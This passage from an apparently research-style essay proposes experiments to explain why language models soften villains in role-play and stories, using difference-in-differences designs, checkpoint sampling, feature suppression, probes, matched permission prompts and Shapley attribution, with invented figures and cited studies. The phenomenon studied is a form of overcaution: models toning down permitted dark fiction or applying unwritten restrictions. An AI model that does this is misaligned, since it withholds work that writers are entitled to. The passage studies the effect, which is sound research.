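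Suppose the average fidelity scores are as follows. They are invented, on the scale that Moral RolePlay uses. The role-played hero gets 3.2 and the role-played villain 2.6. The narrated hero also gets 3.2, but the narrated villain gets 3.0. The *difference in differences* is

(3.2 − 2.6) − (3.2 − 3.0) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

So two thirds of the role-play gap (0.4 of 0.6) depends on the model voicing the character. The remaining 0.2 appears in both formats and could come from content rules, sharpening, raters' dislike of cruelty or the difficulty of writing villains.

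Testing heroes as well as villains keeps the researchers from mistaking an easier format for an effect specific to villains. If the narrated hero had scored 3.6 instead of 3.2, the gap between hero and villain would have been 0.6 in both formats. The difference in differences would then have been zero, even though the narrated villain still scored higher than the role-played one.

A test of this size would give only a rough estimate. With 200 characters in each of the four groups, and assuming that scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference in differences is √(4/200), or about 0.14. The 95 percent interval around 0.4 would run from about 0.12 to 0.68, or from a fifth of the role-play gap to more than all of it. Using the same characters in both formats and collecting several replies per character should each narrow the interval.

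If models softened villains about equally in role-play and in stories, that would count against the version of entanglement in which the assistant's traits persist in the characters it voices. It wouldn't rule out those traits leaking into everything the model writes. If models softened villains much more in role-play, sharpening and raters' dislike of darkness couldn't explain all of the softening unless they affected the two formats differently. Content rules couldn't either, unless safety training had made models warier of role-play than of requests for a story. That would be less likely if models also softened egoists who break no rule much more in role-play.

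The main confound is that the role-play prompt also makes Edmund the user. The model may soften Agnes because it has learned to look after users, whatever character it is voicing. In a third version of the prompt, the model could play Agnes while the user plays a stage director who passes on Edmund's lines. If Agnes becomes ruthless in that version, the softening comes more from how the model treats users than from voicing a character.

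### Many samples at each stage of training

Softening could mean that cunning scenes have become rare or that the model no longer produces them at all. One reply per prompt can't distinguish these. If a scene has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A cunning line that a model writes in 5 percent of samples has a 99 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. If the model writes it in 0.08 percent of samples, that chance is about 8 percent, and researchers would need roughly 3,700 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

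Finding no cunning scenes in 100 samples doesn't prove that the ability is gone. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, and the samples test only one prompt. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B (2026) explain why an employee had reported his colleagues, or had kept quiet, after they gave customers misleading advice. Across four conditions with 100 completions each, the model named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 0 to 1 percent of completions, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. The model could therefore come up with a malicious motive, even though it almost never did so with the original prompts. However, explaining someone's motives is a different task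 from playing a villain, and people would presumably also mention malice more often after reading about a grudge.

To test this on villains, researchers would take a model family whose developer publishes intermediate versions, such as OLMo, and collect several hundred scenes per prompt from each version, for both heroes and villains. They would measure the share of faithful scenes and how much the scenes vary. If the share of faithful scenes falls while the villain's scenes stay as varied, sharpening is the wrong explanation. If heroes and villains lose the same amount of variety, and dark scenes become no rarer than harmless scenes that were equally rare at first, there is no sign of a tilt. That result would count against the explanations in all three of the table's other columns.

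With open models, researchers can avoid the problem of rare samples by giving each version a fixed set of continuations and reading off their probabilities. The invented figures for Agnes show how this separates the two effects. Before tuning, she shouts with probability 50 percent, has a change of heart with 30 and quietly persuades Edmund with 15. After tuning with both effects, the figures are 47.3, 51.1 and 1.3. Shouting and persuasion are both malicious, so a tilt can't change the odds between them. Those odds have gone from 3.3 to about 37, which is 3.3 cubed, so γ is 3. The same exponent would raise the odds of shouting against a change of heart from 1.67 to 4.6. They are actually about 0.93, a fifth of that, so the tilt has cut malicious moves to a fifth of their weight. With real scenes, the researchers would fit

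log π_tuned = γ log π_before − t · (darkness) + constant

over many continuations of each prompt, where t is the strength of the tilt. This estimates sharpening and tilt together, but it can't tell whether a rule, raters' taste or the assistant persona caused the tilt.

The main confound is that base and chat models take prompts in different formats. Giving every version raw text removes this confound but introduces another, because a chat model may drop the assistant persona outside its usual format. Researchers should therefore test the tuned versions in both formats. If a tuned model writes a ruthless Agnes in raw text and a repentant one in a conversation, that would be evidence for entanglement, or for a rule that the model applies only in conversations.

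### Turning down the assistant's traits

Researchers can also test whether the assistant persona softens the villain by suppressing features associated with that persona. They would start with features for candour and for comforting the user, then record how strongly these fire while a model speaks as Agnes. If the features cause the softening, they should be stronger in her softer lines. But comforting Edmund is also part of her method, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that the features cause the softening. The researchers would then suppress the features during her speech and have judges compare the new scenes with the old ones. Her lines should break no content rule, because otherwise any change might come from disabling a safety check.

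If suppression removes the traits from the ordinary assistant but leaves Agnes as soft as before, entanglement through those traits is unlikely. If it makes the portrayal of Agnes more faithful without changing how heroes are portrayed, the other accounts can't explain the whole effect unless the model applies its rules through the same features.

Steering has a large confound of its own, because any strong push may change Agnes. When Danilov and colleagues pushed Gemma's activations in 50 random directions at each of three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of the directions consistently changed the text. The test therefore needs random directions of equal strength for comparison. Suppressing four of the 15 assistant features also made the text more literary, which judges could mistake for a better villain. A null result would be ambiguous too. The same researchers found that deleting one feature rarely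 changed the behaviour they had linked to it, probably because the model stores the same information in several places, so it would be safer to suppress several related features together.

A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, could show at what point the malice disappears. Wu and Shi trained one on short texts stating that someone wanted to cause harm. They compared its reading with the model's own rating of a doctor who had reported a colleague for fraud. On a scale where the texts stating the motive score 1, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02 when he reported the fraud within his clinic, a difference within the margin of error. When the scenario stated the motive, the probe's reading rose to at least 0.90. The model had apparently hardly formed a suspicion of malice when the motive was unstated, rather than forming one and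 hiding it.

If Agnes speaks a mild line while the probe gives a high reading for malice, that would fit a check on the output. A low reading would suggest that the model never set up a malicious character. But her prompt already describes her as a remorseless poisoner, so the probe might detect that description rather than what the model is about to make her do. Researchers would have to show that the reading predicts her next action, for instance by comparing scenes in which the same prompt led to a faithful line and a soft one.

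### Why permission is ambiguous

Telling a model that dark fiction is allowed cannot by itself confirm the rules account, because Agnes could improve for at least three reasons. The permission may lift a rule. It may move the model away from its assistant persona, since a publisher of crime novels is an unusual setting for an assistant. Or the words "violence and deceit" may give the model more information about the kind of villain the user wants.

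A control prompt of equal length and detail can remove some of this ambiguity. Each of these three instructions to the model has 21 words:

> This service publishes crime fiction for adults, and our content policy permits dark themes, including violence and deceit, in every story.

> This service publishes crime fiction for adults, and our readers often discuss dark themes, including violence and deceit, in every story.

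> This service publishes crime fiction for adults, and our style guide requires British spelling, including dialogue and titles, in every story.

All three prompts mention a publisher of crime fiction, so that setting should affect them equally. The first two mention the same dark themes, but only the first permits them. If the first did better than the second, that would be evidence for a content rule. If both beat the third by the same margin, the improvement came from mentioning the themes, and the permission added nothing. The prompts can't exclude every alternative, because a model may read the second as implied permission.

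Controls of this kind can have their own effects. Wu and Shi matched their grudge sentence with one of the same length about moving an armchair, and in one condition 7 percent of completions still mentioned malice. Experiments should also test the same prompts on heroes. When Jun and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to stay in character, the gap between its scores in moral and immoral scenes narrowed from 6.0 points to 3.6, mostly because the score in moral scenes fell by 1.6.

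OpenAI's published policy already allows Agnes to deceive Edmund. If giving OpenAI's models permission still had a clear advantage, that would suggest they had learned an unwritten restriction.

### Conditions that researchers have already crossed

Existing studies cover the comparison of checkpoints better than any other part of the design. Jun and colleagues measured fidelity to a character at three stages of OLMo's post-training, but they had no base model, and they set the temperature to zero, so there was no spread of samples to examine. Li and colleagues had the base model and repeated samples, but they didn't measure fidelity. Nobody seems to have combined the two designs.

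In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the model's own contribution to a character's choices. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had six models from 2026 play the characters from there. At each decision, they also generated a choice without the character's personality and motives, keeping only a name, a location and memories. A judge placed every action on a five-step scale (yield, hold, press, oppose, cross a line). In about three quarters of 2,824 decisions, the choice generated without the personality was one the character would have accepted anyway.

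When the character's profile called for crossing a line, the model chose something milder 20 percent of the time. When the profile called for one of the three mildest actions, the model fell short in at most 3 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. One of their characters, Isolde, told interviewers at every stage of the story that her supremacy mattered more than any moral restraint, but she backed down at a moment that called for force. The model also backed down at that moment when it wasn't given her personality.

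The 20 percent is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it seems. Crossing a line is the top of the scale, so every miss there has to be milder. At the other end, the models missed 33 percent of the calls to yield, always by acting more forcefully. Their characters may have been drifting from both directions towards pressing, by far the most common call. The default was not especially mild either. Even without the personality, the model crossed a line 66 percent of the time when the profile called for it, though the memories may have kept some of the character's malice.

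The scale also groups deception with force and threats. If Maeve threatened the king when she should be lying to him, she would still count as fully faithful, so the scale misses the form of softening that matters most for her. And the default that ANIMASK isolates combines the model's learned rules, its raters' tastes and the assistant's traits.

Yi and colleagues tested only role-play, and Danilov and colleagues used harmless characters, so neither study compared the same villain in role-play and in narration. No published experiment appears to have measured villain fidelity while varying danger separately from malice, tested permission against an equally long control, or drawn enough scenes from one prompt to find a rare one in which the villain is cunning.

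### Estimating shares when several causes act together

Even if every test succeeded, it would be hard to say what percentage of the softening comes from rules and what percentage from the persona. The invented figures for Agnes show why. Sharpening and tilt together lower the probability that she quietly persuades Edmund from 15 percent to 1.3 percent, a drop of 13.7 points. Sharpening alone would lower it to 2.2 percent, a drop of 12.8 points, and tilt alone to 6.25 percent, a drop of 8.75 points. The two separate drops add up to about 21.6 points, which is more than the original 15.

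Working backwards from the finished model gives the opposite problem, because the separate gains add up to less than half of the total drop. Removing sharpening would raise the probability from 1.3 to 6.25 percent, and removing tilt would raise it only to 2.2 percent, for a combined gain of 5.9 points. Each cause appears to have a large effect when it acts first and a small one when the other has already caused most of the drop.

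One solution is to average each cause's effect over every order in which the causes could act, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. In this example it assigns 8.9 points to sharpening and 4.8 to tilt, or 65 and 35 percent, which add up to the whole effect. But the shares depend on how the effect is measured. Sharpening divides the odds of persuasion relative to a change of heart by 4, and tilt divides them by 5, so on a logarithmic scale tilt has the larger share, 54 percent. Tilt has no effect on the odds of persuasion relative to shouting. Researchers who report shares should therefore say which failure they are explaining, because the cause of Agnes's repentance may contribute very little to Maeve's rage.

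A practical study could cross three changes: permission or its control, role-play or narration, and one scene at a time or several different ones at once. That makes eight conditions, each tested with heroes and villains. Publishing all eight results instead of one set of percentages would show whether, for example, permission helps only in role-play. None of the changes completely removes the cause it targets. Asking for several scenes recovers only some of the lost variety, so the study would probably understate how much of the softening is due to sharpening.

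The explanations are harder to tell apart when one cause produces another. Suppose a rule against deceit made the assistant persona candid, and that candour then leaked into Agnes. Suppressing the candour would make Agnes deceitful again, and researchers would attribute her softening to entanglement, even though it would not have happened without the rule. No test on the finished model can reveal this history. A developer could investigate it by training two copies from the same checkpoint, one with the safety examples and one with the same number of neutral examples, and then running the story and activation tests on both. If candour leaks into Agnes only in the copy trained on the safety examples, the rule is the original cause and affects her through the assistant persona.
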